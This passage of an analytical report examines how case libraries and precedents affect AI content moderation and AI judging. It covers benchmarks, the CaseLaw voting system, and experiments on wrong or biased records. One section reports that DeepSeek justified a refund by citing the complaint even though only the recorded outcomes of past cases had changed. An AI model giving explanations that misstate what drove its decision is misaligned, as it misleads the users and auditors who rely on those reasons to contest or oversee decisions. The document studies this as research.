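Two of the researchers then judged these disputes independently. They agreed in 60% of cases on which model had better support in the policy, but in only 40% on which had made the better decision. Some disagreement was to be expected because they could also answer "both" or "neither". But both researchers had worked with the policy for thousands of posts, and more careful reading evidently didn't resolve the disputes.

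A precedent might help here if it included a reason. Suppose the platform keeps the post about the politician and records that criticism of public figures outweighs crude language. Under Horty's reason model, the next moderator would have to follow that ranking or distinguish the new case from this one. The examples in ModerationBench couldn't establish such a ranking because each consisted of only a post and a label.

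### Five precedents and the same possible answers

A case library can raise a model's score by narrowing the rules it chooses from, even if the model learns nothing from the cases. Suppose a Reddit community has 15 rules and the retrieved cases involve only two of them. A model that may choose only between those two, or no violation, has an easier task than one that must consider all 15. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) removed this advantage by testing each model on the full set of rules, first without and then with the five nearest precedents, and allowing the same answers both times.

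The two models, Jev and Laya, read text as a language model does but return only a choice or a probability, with no written reasoning. The Reddit test uses pairs of comments from the same discussion, one of which breaks a rule of that community. The Facebook test has 3,302 sentences and 41 categories of the company's hate-speech policy. A model had to name the right rule or correctly answer that the text broke none. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

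| Test | Jev, rules | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, six largest communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Reddit, full test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Precedents clearly helped Jev. Its Reddit scores are still modest compared with the 50% a moderator would get by keeping every comment, since half of the comments break no rule. But the task is hard, and GPT-5.2 scored only 55% on the full test set when given just the comment.

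Jev's gain was smaller on the full Reddit test, probably because many communities had few useful precedents. When a comment broke a civility rule, the five nearest cases included a violation of that rule about half the time, compared with only 17% of the time for rules against piracy. This problem would be worse for exceptions, since they are much rarer than ordinary violations.

On the Facebook test, precedents mostly helped Jev find the right part of the policy. It matched 54.3% of violations to the correct category, up from 27.6% without precedents. Its accuracy on the simpler question of whether a sentence broke the policy at all rose only from 71.2% to 76.6%. Naming the right clause still matters to users who want to appeal.

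Laya's results suggest that not every model benefits from precedents. With Facebook's rules alone, it flagged almost every sentence, including the acceptable ones. With precedents it did almost the same, although it named the right category more often. In another test, which used 14,046 tweets and no written rules, precedents raised Jev's accuracy from 69.7% to 74.0% but lowered Laya's from 74.5% to 52.9%, as Laya labeled far more tweets offensive.

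Neither model explains its decisions, so a user could dispute only the precedents that the system retrieved. These would give the user something specific to challenge, provided the platform disclosed them. Jev also reports its confidence, which could help a platform decide which posts to send to a person. With precedents, Jev reported at least 80% confidence in 72% of its decisions on ModerationBench posts. Of those decisions, 94% were correct, compared with 87% overall. Laya's confident decisions were slightly less accurate than its average.

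### Why the results differ

That last test used posts from the same benchmark on which the nearest cases had caused so many false alarms, yet here the nearest cases helped. Mazzoni and Failla replaced the images with written descriptions and pooled 3,689 posts from all four sets. With the five nearest precedents, Jev's F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.79. (These scores aren't comparable with Gemini's 0.60, because 30% of the pooled posts were unsafe and harmful posts are easier to find when there are more of them.)

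The most likely explanation is the mix of examples, though this is an inference, since nobody varied only the mix. In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, violations outnumbered safe examples by nine to one, and all the safe ones came from organizations. For a crude but harmless joke, the search for similar cases would return ten rude posts with the same swear words and ten safe posts from organizations such as newspapers and universities, so every example that resembled the joke would be a violation. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five most similar posts, whether or not they broke a rule, from a pool that was 70% safe, so the results for the same joke could include similar jokes that broke no rule.

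The mix can't fully explain this, because the random and prototypical examples had the same nine-to-one ratio and caused fewer false alarms. The extra false alarms seem to come from combining very similar violations with very dissimilar safe posts. The two studies also used different models and numbers of examples, which may account for some of the gap.

A platform could easily build a case library that leaves out most exceptions, because the simplest way to fill one is to copy the enforcement log, which consists mostly of removals. The EU's database of moderation decisions has the same gap. A model that searched such a library for cases similar to a war photograph would find many photographs that were removed and few, if any, that were left up. To be useful for exceptions, the library has to include posts that somebody considered removing and deliberately kept.

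The quality of the decisions recorded with past cases probably mattered too. Majumdar and colleagues took their harmful examples from Bluesky's own labels. The researchers considered 16% of the labeled posts in the benchmark harmless, so perhaps one in six of the examples was also mislabeled. Prototypical examples may have worked better partly because a post close to the average for its label is more likely to be a clear case. In the rerun, the precedents instead carried the researchers' own judgments, which were made much more carefully.

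Those judgments also served as the correct answers, much as the moderators' decisions did in Chen and Zhang's Reddit experiment. Precedents seem to help most when the people who made the old decisions also judge the new ones. Precedents pass on a decision-maker's habits, good or bad, including those never written into the rules. Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents may reproduce past bias and inconsistency. Knowing where each precedent came from makes the problem visible, but someone still has to correct it.

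The written rules also varied in quality. Reddit guidelines tend to be short, whereas the Bluesky policy had detailed instructions and exceptions. Adding these details roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. A thorough policy may already contain much of what a model would otherwise learn from examples, and it is cheaper to use. Past decisions are more useful when a platform's rules are vague or its moderators don't follow them closely. Jev's gains came from using both rules and past decisions, which supports Caputo's recommendation, but none of these studies gave a leading model both the full policy and good precedents.

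### What a test of exceptions would need

None of the three studies measured newsworthiness exceptions directly. They tested whether a model could tell that a post broke a rule, and an exception is only considered after that. The judges of ModerationBench looked at each post in isolation, without replies or linked pages, but one of the four nearly identical videos of the Mexican assassination came down mainly because of a link.

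All the precedents in these studies were also of the weaker kind, which gives no reason for the decision. The tests therefore provide little evidence of what a model could do with a recorded explanation such as "kept, because this channel archives evidence".

A direct test would use posts that plainly break a rule, including some that specialists allowed and some that they refused to allow. The model would judge them first with only the policy, then with past outcomes added, and finally with the reasons for those outcomes as well. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether writing down reasons is worth the effort. Meta could run this test with its own allowances and refusals. Outsiders would have to rely on the Oversight Board's rulings, which give detailed reasons but cover only a handful of posts under most rules.

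## CaseLaw, a moderation system that votes by precedent

Researchers at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform also known as RedNote, have come closer to testing exceptions. They built a set of posts with two decisions each, one from before a rule gained new exceptions and one from after. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this set to test CaseLaw, a system that decides each post by a vote among the most similar past cases. CaseLaw doesn't need the written policy because no language model makes the final decision.

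### From a post to a vote

A post goes through these steps:

1. A model called NoteCap reads the title, text, hashtags, images and video, and fills in a kind of form. In one post, a woman recounts that a man slapped her during an argument in a car, and asks whether all men are like that. The form quotes her words as evidence, gives the style as "complaint" and the topic as domestic violence, and sums up her main claim.
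2. An embedding model turns the form into an embedding, or vector.
3. Software finds the 16 past cases with the most similar vectors.
4. Each of these cases may vote only if its similarity to the new post reaches the case's own threshold.
5. Each eligible case casts one vote for its recorded decision, which is safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. The decision with the most votes wins. In a tie, the side with the higher average similarity wins.
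6. If no case is eligible, the post goes to a human.

In symbols, let N₁₆(x) be the 16 cases nearest to a new post x. Case i has similarity sᵢ to the post, threshold τᵢ and recorded decision yᵢ. The eligible cases are

E(x) = {i ∈ N₁₆(x) : sᵢ ≥ τᵢ},

and the number of votes for a decision c is

V(c) = |{i ∈ E(x) : yᵢ = c}|.

CaseLaw chooses the c with the largest V(c).

Xiaohongshu trained NoteCap once and froze it, so a policy change affects only the case library. The researchers set the thresholds by trying different values on a separate set of posts and counting the violations CaseLaw caught and the safe posts it wrongly flagged. Cases that only hint at hostility get higher thresholds, so they vote only on very similar posts. This works roughly like distinguishing in court, since it keeps a precedent from governing a case that is too different. But the threshold applies to overall similarity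 and can't identify which difference matters.

### One edited record

Suppose a woman posts that her ex-husband hid his gambling debts from her for six years. Suppose also, for brevity, that CaseLaw consults only the five nearest cases.

| Past case | Similarity | Threshold | Recorded decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman says her husband secretly spent their savings | 0.91 | 0.85 | mid-risk | mid-risk |
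| Woman lists her boyfriend's lies and adds that men are all the same | 0.88 | 0.84 | mid-risk | mid-risk |
| Sarcastic joke about how well husbands handle money | 0.86 | 0.90 | high-risk | none |
| Couple explain how they paid off his debts together | 0.83 | 0.80 | safe | safe |
| Lawyer explains who is liable for a spouse's debts | 0.79 | 0.82 | safe | none |

Mid-risk wins by two votes to one. The platform then decides to exempt factual posts about a single person. Moderators relabel the savings case as safe because it concerns only one husband. They leave the boyfriend case unchanged because its author generalizes about men. Safe now wins by two votes to one, although the new post, the model, the similarities and the thresholds are the same.

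With 16 voters, editing one record often won't change the outcome. If the vote were ten to six, moderators would have to change three of the ten records to reverse it. To find the affected cases, they search the library with example posts and keywords, then read the results and update the decisions and stored reasons. An exemption therefore takes effect only in the parts of the library where they find enough of the old cases.

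No single precedent binds CaseLaw. Even a past case identical to the new post has only one vote, so 15 merely similar cases can outvote it, whereas under the *a fortiori* test the identical case would decide the outcome.

### Four exemptions from a vague rule

The rule in the test concerns hostility between men and women, which Chinese platforms and regulators call "gender antagonism". *Constructing Gender Antagonism* (Guan and Shang, 2026) studies how another platform, Weibo, enforces a similar rule. Weibo removed about 640,000 posts under it in 2025, but its standards are vague. In 2022, for example, a jury of Weibo users voted 333 to 173 against a post that said good men are like ghosts, in that everyone believes they exist but nobody has seen one. Most of the jury cases Weibo published include no reason for the ruling.

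The platforms don't fully control what the term means either. China's internet regulator has increasingly tied it to opposition to marriage and childbearing, according to Guan and Shang. In February 2026 the regulator announced another campaign against such content, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*.

Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 public posts, and 20 expert moderators sorted them into the four risk levels. The researchers then applied four exemption rules written by content-safety experts, which changed the decisions on 10,000 posts. An exempt post moves to a lower risk level. A post can qualify if it does one of the following:

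- It expresses feelings without hostility, such as missing someone or frustration at not finding a partner.
- It promotes constructive views, for instance by encouraging men and women to solve problems amicably.
- It gives legal or safety information without linking it to real events, social trends or public controversies.
- It describes a specific individual factually and doesn't generalize to men or women as a group.

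The exemption for legal information is almost the reverse of Meta's newsworthiness allowance, because advice on how to get a restraining order loses the exemption if the author connects it to a case in the news. The exemption for individuals requires the description to be factual, but a true story about a violent husband and an invented one may read exactly alike. If they do, they will have the same neighbors in the library and get the same outcome.

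### Before and after the change

The researchers used 40,000 of the posts for training and for CaseLaw's library, and set aside 5,000 for testing. They compared CaseLaw with other systems, including Class-RAG (Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta, 2024) and a language model fine-tuned on past decisions, without a library. Class-RAG retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, and a specially trained language model reads them before it decides. The table gives each system's precision and recall in percent, averaged over the four risk levels.

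| System | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |

CaseLaw hardly declined, while Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model lost 11 to 14 points. Most of this difference probably comes from which systems received the new decisions. Lu and colleagues updated the affected records in CaseLaw's library, but they don't mention editing Class-RAG's library, which they call "editable", or retraining the fine-tuned model on the revised decisions.

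The size of the losses also suggests that neither fine-tuning nor Class-RAG received them. Fine-tuning lost 11 points of average recall and Class-RAG lost 12.5. These losses are similar to that of a language model with retrieved examples, which kept its old records by design and fell 11 points, from 64.9% to 53.8%.

A rough calculation also suggests that Class-RAG mostly kept giving its old answers. The exemptions changed the correct answer for a fifth of the posts. If Class-RAG had changed none of its answers, it would have kept about four-fifths of its 78.6% recall, or 63%, plus a little for old mistakes that the exemptions made correct. That is close to the 66.1% it scored.

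If this is what happened, the experiment shows that a system with the new decisions beats systems without them, which isn't surprising. CaseLaw's lead of about five points over Class-RAG before the change is a fairer measure of the method. CaseLaw had a similar lead on CoPro, a public set of safe and unsafe prompts, where no policy changed. The experiment doesn't show how many of the affected cases moderators would find in practice.

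Class-RAG might have struggled even with an updated library. When Chen and colleagues reversed every decision in its library and removed the explanations, the model switched from safe to unsafe on 99.5% of the safe examples, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute this to the safety training of the underlying model, Llama 3. Newer models may behave differently from Llama 3, a small model from 2024, but exemptions require the switch from unsafe to safe that it rarely made. In CaseLaw, a vote for safe counts as much as a vote for high-risk, so edits work equally well in both directions, which is a good argument for not letting a language model make the final decision.

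The weakest system in the test was a language model that had the written policy but no past cases. Its precision and recall averaged about 50% before the change. It was a fairly small open model, so a leading one might have done better. But the gap is far larger than on ModerationBench, where examples and a detailed policy tied. This fits the idea that past decisions help most when the rule is vague.

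### The same post five times

In the simplest test of CaseLaw's consistency, Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 posts through NoteCap five times each, and each post's five nearest cases were the same every time. When general models filled in the form instead, small differences in their descriptions led to different precedents. The table shows how often the five nearest cases changed.

| Model that describes the post | Safe posts | Unsafe posts |
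|---|---|---|
| NoteCap | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 22.6% | 17.5% |

These figures measure changes in the precedents, not in the outcomes, and many of the changes probably didn't affect the vote. A system can also easily be repeatable without being accurate. In another test, when the researchers skipped NoteCap and turned the raw text directly into a vector, the results were just as stable, but precision on safe posts was 66%, compared with 86% with NoteCap.

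NoteCap's form therefore largely determines which similarities count, and freezing the model keeps those criteria from changing. NoteCap reads the content of a post but not who posted it. If a later exemption applied only to news organizations, CaseLaw would have trouble telling a newsroom's post from anyone else's copy of it, even if moderators corrected every relevant record.

A harder test would change irrelevant details in each post. Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG this way, with changes such as typos and extra spaces. Replacing letters with similar-looking characters lowered its score from a perfect 1.000 to 0.805. Lu and colleagues report no such test for CaseLaw, so it isn't clear whether a user could get a different outcome by rewording a post.

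### Lopsided and repetitive libraries

CaseLaw's average F1 rose from 64.0% to 83.8% as its library grew from 1,000 to 40,000 cases. But Lu and colleagues warn that the mix of cases matters too, because a decision can win votes just by being common in the library. When the largest category had eight times as many cases as the smallest, F1 fell to 69.3%, and recall in the category that CaseLaw recognized worst fell from 76.6% to 51.4%.

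This is a serious problem for exceptions, such as Meta's newsworthiness allowances, which are usually far rarer than that. A platform could store only a small sample of its removals, but it would then have fewer precedents for correct removals.

The other warning concerns near-duplicate cases. When they made up three-quarters of the library, F1 fell to 69.5%. If a platform wrongly removed a viral video and stored each removed copy as a separate case, copies of that one mistake could fill all 16 places in a vote. They would also outvote better precedents on posts that are merely similar, whereas a faulty entry in a matching bank affects only copies of the same content. Sixteen copies of one decision should count once, because they don't carry the weight of 16 judges who each reached the same conclusion.

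CaseLaw's own decisions can become precedents. CaseLaw keeps these decisions in a separate store, and moderators check a sample from each batch. If they agree with at least 95% of the sample, the batch can enter the library. But if 4% of the posts in a batch deserved an exemption and CaseLaw missed every one, moderators would still agree with about 96% of its decisions. The batch would probably pass, and the missed exemptions would count against similar posts later.

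### Contesting a vote and changing the law

CaseLaw's votes are easy to trace. A platform could show a user which cases voted on her post, how similar they were to it and what moderators had decided in each. This is more specific than most removal notices. Each case also has a written reason, which auditors can read but which doesn't affect the outcome. Even if the user proves that the reason for a precedent doesn't apply to her post, the precedent still gets its vote, because only similarity counts.

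To change the result, she would need a moderator to overrule the vote or correct the records. CaseLaw sends a post to a human only when no case is eligible. Lu and colleagues count those posts as misses in their recall figures, but they don't report how many there were or describe an appeal for users. An appeal could work well here because a moderator who reversed a decision could also correct the precedents behind it, which would automatically help the next user with a similar post. That didn't happen with the Colombian police cartoon.

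The same feature lets the platform change the rules by editing records. If the exemptions affected the same share of the library as of the other posts, moderators had to change about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases. Four new clauses in a written policy are easy to notice by comparing two versions, but in CaseLaw the same change is spread over thousands of entries. The platform could also permanently stop a precedent from voting by raising its threshold high enough, without changing its recorded decision.

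Lu and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions of the changed decisions and lists of the affected cases. An auditor with these records and the old thresholds could reconstruct what happened. Anyone else would see only that similar posts had begun to get different outcomes. This matters a lot for a rule like the one on gender antagonism, because a platform under pressure from a regulator could tighten it without publishing anything.

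### Precedents that carry their reasons

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, built almost the opposite system, which checks images against 11 policies on subjects such as hate, violence and spam. It finds the most similar past case and gives a language model that case's policy and written reason, but not the recorded decision. With only 16 example images per policy, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.726, compared with 0.584 when the prompt contained all 11 policies and no precedents.

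In a separate comparison, leaving out the reasons lowered F1 by about two percentage points, and so did leaving out the policy definitions. Reasons may matter more than the small drop suggests, because they overlap with the definitions and either can partly replace the other. One stored reason, for example, nearly names the policy: a bottle marked "Drugs" suggests drug use, "which is an illegal activity". Without any precedent, F1 was 17 points lower.

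Much of the benefit of precedents probably came from pointing the model to the right policy. When GPT-4o had to check only one policy, precedents raised its F1 by 6 points instead of 14.

The reasons in this library also came from a model. It judged each example image and explained its verdict, and the researchers stored the explanation if the verdict was correct. If the verdict was wrong, the model criticized its own description of the image and tried again, which raised the share of usable examples from 75% to 90%. No person checked the explanations, so a correct verdict with a poor explanation could become a precedent. The loss of two points therefore measures what a model's own explanations add in ordinary cases. A moderator's reason for an exception could well add more, because the post looks like a violation and only the reason explains why it stayed up.

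CaseLaw could use such reasons and still decide by vote. Before each vote, a language model could check whether the reason stored with a case applies to the new post, and exclude the case if it doesn't. In the invented example, the model would exclude the case about the boyfriend's lies, because the woman writing about her ex-husband didn't generalize about men. Users could then argue about reasons instead of similarity scores. CaseLaw would probably become less repeatable, since a language model may not judge every reason the same way twice.

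## What a recorded decision does to a close call

In CaseLaw, a past case affects a new post only through its vote, which anyone with the records can count. When a language model reads past cases in its prompt, nobody can see how much weight each one gets, or whether the model responds to the facts of a case or only to its outcome. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, ran an experiment that separated the effect of the facts from that of the outcome. In their study, a model reads a written policy, a new case about a refund or claim, and a few old cases, then decides. Moderation with a case library has the same form.

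### One refund request

A customer bought a survival game on Steam, an online game store, and asked for a refund nine days later, after three hours of play. An update had removed the online co-op mode that the store page advertised. Steam's policy, in the researchers' paraphrase, guarantees a refund if the customer asks within 14 days and has played for less than two hours. Outside those limits a refund is discretionary, so this customer had a decent argument for a refund but wasn't entitled to one.

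DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received the policy, the request and three past cases with the same complaint but weaker claims. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. Another had a cheating ban on the game, and the third had owned it for 200 days and played for 120 hours. When all three cases were marked DENY, DeepSeek approved the new request in none of six tries. When the researchers changed only those decisions to APPROVE, it approved the request in all six. Without any past cases, it approved the request once in six tries.

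### Outcomes pull one way and facts the other

The full experiment used 65 close calls under nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty. DeepSeek had approved each request in one, two or three of four trial runs. For every request, one of the researchers wrote six near-copies with a few details changed, three with facts that supported approval and three with facts that supported denial. DeepSeek then decided the request beside one set of three, with APPROVE, DENY or nothing recorded under them. These were its approval rates:

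| Recorded decision | Facts favor approval | Facts favor denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| none | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Write a(f, d) for the approval rate beside past cases with facts f and recorded decision d. The effect of the recorded decisions is the average difference between the top and bottom rows:

L = ½[(44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)] = 41.7 points.

The effect of the facts comes from the middle row, where no decision can interfere:

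F = a(favor approval, none) − a(favor denial, none) = 33.1 − 59.2, or about −26 points.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern on the same requests. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions (L) | +41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) | +32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) |
| Facts (F) | −26.2 (−40.0 to −12.8) | −21.0 (−35.4 to −9.5) |

Both models had instructions to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts of the request, but the recorded decisions still influenced their answers. On a separate set of invented policies, the recorded decisions also shifted Claude Haiku 5.5's answers by 31 points. Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced the effect on those policies from 55 points to 38, but it also made DeepSeek much stricter in general, which may explain part of the reduction.

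The facts had the more surprising effect, since three good claims made the model less likely to approve a fourth. Even when those three claims were recorded with the correct decision, APPROVE, DeepSeek approved 44% of the requests, compared with 55% when it had no past cases. A platform that filled its case library with its clearest exceptions might therefore get an AI moderator that grants fewer borderline ones.

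### What the model may be responding to

The model may be responding to what the request lacks, since three hours of play looks like a lot next to three customers who each played for less than two. Or it may have a contrast bias, in which strong cases lead it to judge the next one more strictly, much as a decent essay can look poor after three excellent ones.

Yao and colleagues checked whether the effect was a correction towards the right answer. Three people judged 40 of the requests using only the policy. They settled on approval for 19 and denial for 20, and found that one lacked enough information. F was similar in both groups, at −24.6 points (−40.4 to −10.5) where people favored approval and −23.3 (−43.3 to −4.2) where they favored denial. If the good past cases had exposed real defects, they should have lowered approval mainly where people favored denial.

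So the effect isn't only a correction, but this doesn't settle which of the two readings is right. A model can notice a real gap in a request and still exaggerate its importance. The Steam customer had no automatic right to a refund, but might still have deserved a discretionary one. A better test would use strong past cases that succeeded under rules unrelated to anything the request lacks. Such cases would still lower approval if the model has a contrast bias, but not if the first reading is right.

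How a platform should fix the problem depends on the answer. If the model gives too much weight to a real difference, recording a reason that explains which differences matter could help. This would probably help less against a contrast bias.

### Less similar precedents

In another run, DeepSeek decided each request alongside near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect of the recorded decisions fell from 42.7 points to 9.0 (0.0 to 16.5). The effect of the facts changed much less, from −29.0 points to −22.3 (−34.8 to −9.3).

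Giving less weight to less similar cases is reasonable. But near-copies are common on a platform, because people repost the same footage with new captions, as they did after the assassination in Mexico. A wrong record would have the most influence on decisions about those near-copies. For an unusual post that resembles nothing in the library, the recorded decisions would give little guidance, but the facts of the retrieved cases could still sway the outcome.

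### Anchoring or reasoning?

A model that anchors on an outcome moves towards the recorded decision whatever the past case was about, while a model that reasons from the case follows the decision only as far as the facts and reasons support it. The Steam example looks like anchoring, but it could also be reasoning from the case. If Steam had really refunded someone who had played for 120 hours, a customer with three hours and the same complaint would have a stronger claim, so the *a fortiori* test would favor approval.

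The approval rates roughly fit that test too. They were highest when the past cases were weak claims marked APPROVE and lowest when they were strong claims marked DENY. However, changing the facts made about as much difference when the past cases had no recorded decision for the model to follow. Separate effects from the outcomes and the facts explain the table just as well as reasoning does.

DeepSeek's explanation for granting the Steam refund was that losing the co-op mode was a valid ground, "as in similar past cases". When the three past cases still contained the same complaint but were marked DENY, DeepSeek refused the refund. A customer or an auditor who read the explanation would think the complaint had led to the refund, although only the recorded decisions had changed.

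A human judge can be more open about this. Bankruptcy judge Norton and law professor Rapoport discussed AI judging in a 2025 column for the *ABI Journal*. Norton said that if the law compels a result she dislikes, she follows it. She may add a footnote to explain that a higher court binds her, and she may urge that court to reconsider. The losing party then knows which precedent decided the case and where to challenge it. This is precedent in Schauer's strict sense, because she follows a decision she thinks is wrong.

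An auditor could test whether a cited precedent affected the outcome by running the case again several times with the recorded decision reversed, then with the precedent removed. If the outcome stays the same, the precedent probably had no effect. If reversing the recorded decision changes the outcome, the record influenced it at least partly, regardless of the explanation given. The platform would have to let the auditor use the same model and prompt.

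### Precedent against sympathy

Precedent also influences decisions when other considerations compete with it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

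Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, and law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran also tried to make the model decide more like the judges. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy, but it acknowledged the sympathetic facts and dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

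They conclude that GPT-4o was the worse judge, since experienced judges are presumably better than students and know when a rule leads to a bad result. That is plausible for judging as a whole, but the experiment only weakly supports it. Being moved by a likeable defendant isn't obviously wise, and a platform wouldn't want its moderators to favor likeable uploaders.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarizes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a follow-up. Human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and no errors.

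A moderator like this would be good at applying a clear rule and at following an exception already on record. It would be less likely to make the first exception, because that requires giving weight to something the rule leaves out. New exceptions would have to come mostly from people, and the model would repeat them, including the bad ones.

### How far a good advocate can move an AI judge

For decisions to be contestable, the decision-maker must respond to arguments without simply rewarding the better writer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 real appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty AI judges, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately,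 then chose between arguments from two different advocates.

The more successful advocate in each pairing won between 58% and 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of cases against the weakest. Each advocate argued either side at random, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of the arguments made no difference.

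Some of this is what a good judge should do. Advocates did slightly better when they had seen the arguments that the lawyers actually made, which suggests that legal content mattered to the AI judges. But two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments only partly agreed with those judges. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did, but neither put GPT-4o last, whereas the AI judges consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their preferences are a weak standard for evaluating the AI judges.

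The effect of argument order is easier to assess, because order should never matter. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments in the pairings of GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. The swap changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, which is no more consistent than tossing a coin.

In most moderation appeals, the user argues for the post and nobody argues against it. The researchers gave each judge an argument against its own earlier decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its decision in 11% of trials when it received only the facts and the argument. The rate rose to 55% when the prompt also included its earlier decision and presented the argument as a user's reply. For GPT-5.1 at its medium reasoning setting, the rate fell from 17% to 11%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones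 may be more consistent. But a platform that lets AI handle appeals should test whether the format of the appeal affects the outcome.

Citing a precedent first seemed to help advocates with most of the judges, though not with Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1. Suttle and Lillis caution that advocates can only cite a strong precedent when they have one, so they may have succeeded because their position was stronger.

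### A library with wrong records

Yao and colleagues also tested what happens when a library contains mistakes. They built one with 468 past cases under six invented policies. For each of 34 close calls, a keyword search retrieved three past cases, nearly all of them near-copies of the request. The researchers reversed a quarter of the library's recorded decisions, choosing them at random in one version and targeting the cases that the search ranked highest in the other.

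They then tried several remedies. In the most thorough one, a model decided each retrieved case again from its facts and the policy, and its answer replaced the stored one. The table shows how many points DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the errors, compared with its decisions when the library was correct.

| What DeepSeek received | Random errors | Targeted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
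| Stored decisions and an instruction to re-derive them | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Stored decisions, majority of four answers | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| Facts only | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Cases re-decided by DeepSeek | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Cases re-decided by Claude Haiku | 3.9 | 9.8 |

The 95% intervals for the stored decisions were 8.1 to 32.4 with random errors and 30.3 to 50.7 with targeted ones. Asking four times and taking the majority didn't help. Repetition reduces random variation, but the same wrong records pushed every answer in the same direction. Hiding the recorded decisions worked well against random errors but less well against targeted ones, probably because it also hid the correct decisions.

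Deciding the cases again removed most of the shift but failed the test the researchers had set in advance. The test required cutting the shift by at least 70% on a stricter score, which also counted new mistakes by the model that re-decided the cases. With random errors, the stored decisions caused a shift of 15.7 points (5.7 to 28.3) on this score. The four versions of the remedy, two of which re-examined only some of the cases in full, cut it by 31% to 50%, and none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero.

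The remedy also affected decisions when the library had no errors to repair. Decisions made with the remedy differed from those based on the stored records 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 15% when DeepSeek simply decided again, although the extra disagreement was clear for only one version. DeepSeek also had an advantage in this test because it had already confirmed most of the library's "correct" decisions.

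A more basic problem with using this remedy for exceptions is that it replaces the stored decision with whatever the written policy requires, while a correct exception departs from the policy's wording. A model that reconsidered the photograph of the stripped prisoner under a plain ban on nudity would mark the exception as an error and change the decision to removal. To avoid this, the check would have to include the recorded reason for the exception or send the disagreement to somebody with the authority to grant exceptions.

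### How one wrong exception spreads

Suppose moderators mistakenly keep three copies of a video that should have come down, and the library stores all three as exceptions. If an AI moderator behaved like DeepSeek did with refunds, it would keep about 74% of similar close calls instead of 29%, or roughly 450 more posts out of every 1,000. If those decisions also entered the library, later searches would find even more support for the original mistake. The mistake could also affect posts with new footage, which the faulty bank entry for the Colombian cartoon could not.

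This is close to a worst case, because all three records are wrong and all three posts are near-copies. One wrong record among three would presumably do less damage.

Wrong refusals can spread in the same way. When shown past cases whose facts supported approval, DeepSeek approved 44% of requests if the recorded decisions were correct and only 6% if they wrongly said DENY. Since removals greatly outnumber exceptions in most enforcement logs, this may be the more common problem.

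The mistake would also be hard to contest. A user whose post was removed because of a cited precedent would probably argue that her facts are different. But if the recorded outcome influenced the model more than those facts did, even a very good argument might not address the real cause. She would need to get the old record corrected, and to do that she would have to know that it existed and was wrong.

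### Close calls are where guidance is wanted

A defender of precedent could reply that the model is doing what it should. Without precedents, its answer on a close call is partly luck, so two users with the same request may get different outcomes. Past decisions make its answers more consistent. If the policy would allow either outcome, the second user can fairly claim the same one as the first.

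This is a good reply when the policy leaves the question open. But Yao and colleagues selected requests on which DeepSeek wavered, and a model can waver even when the policy gives an answer. The people who read the policy settled on an answer for 39 of the 40 requests they judged. So most of these requests had an answer, and a wrong record could lead the model away from it.

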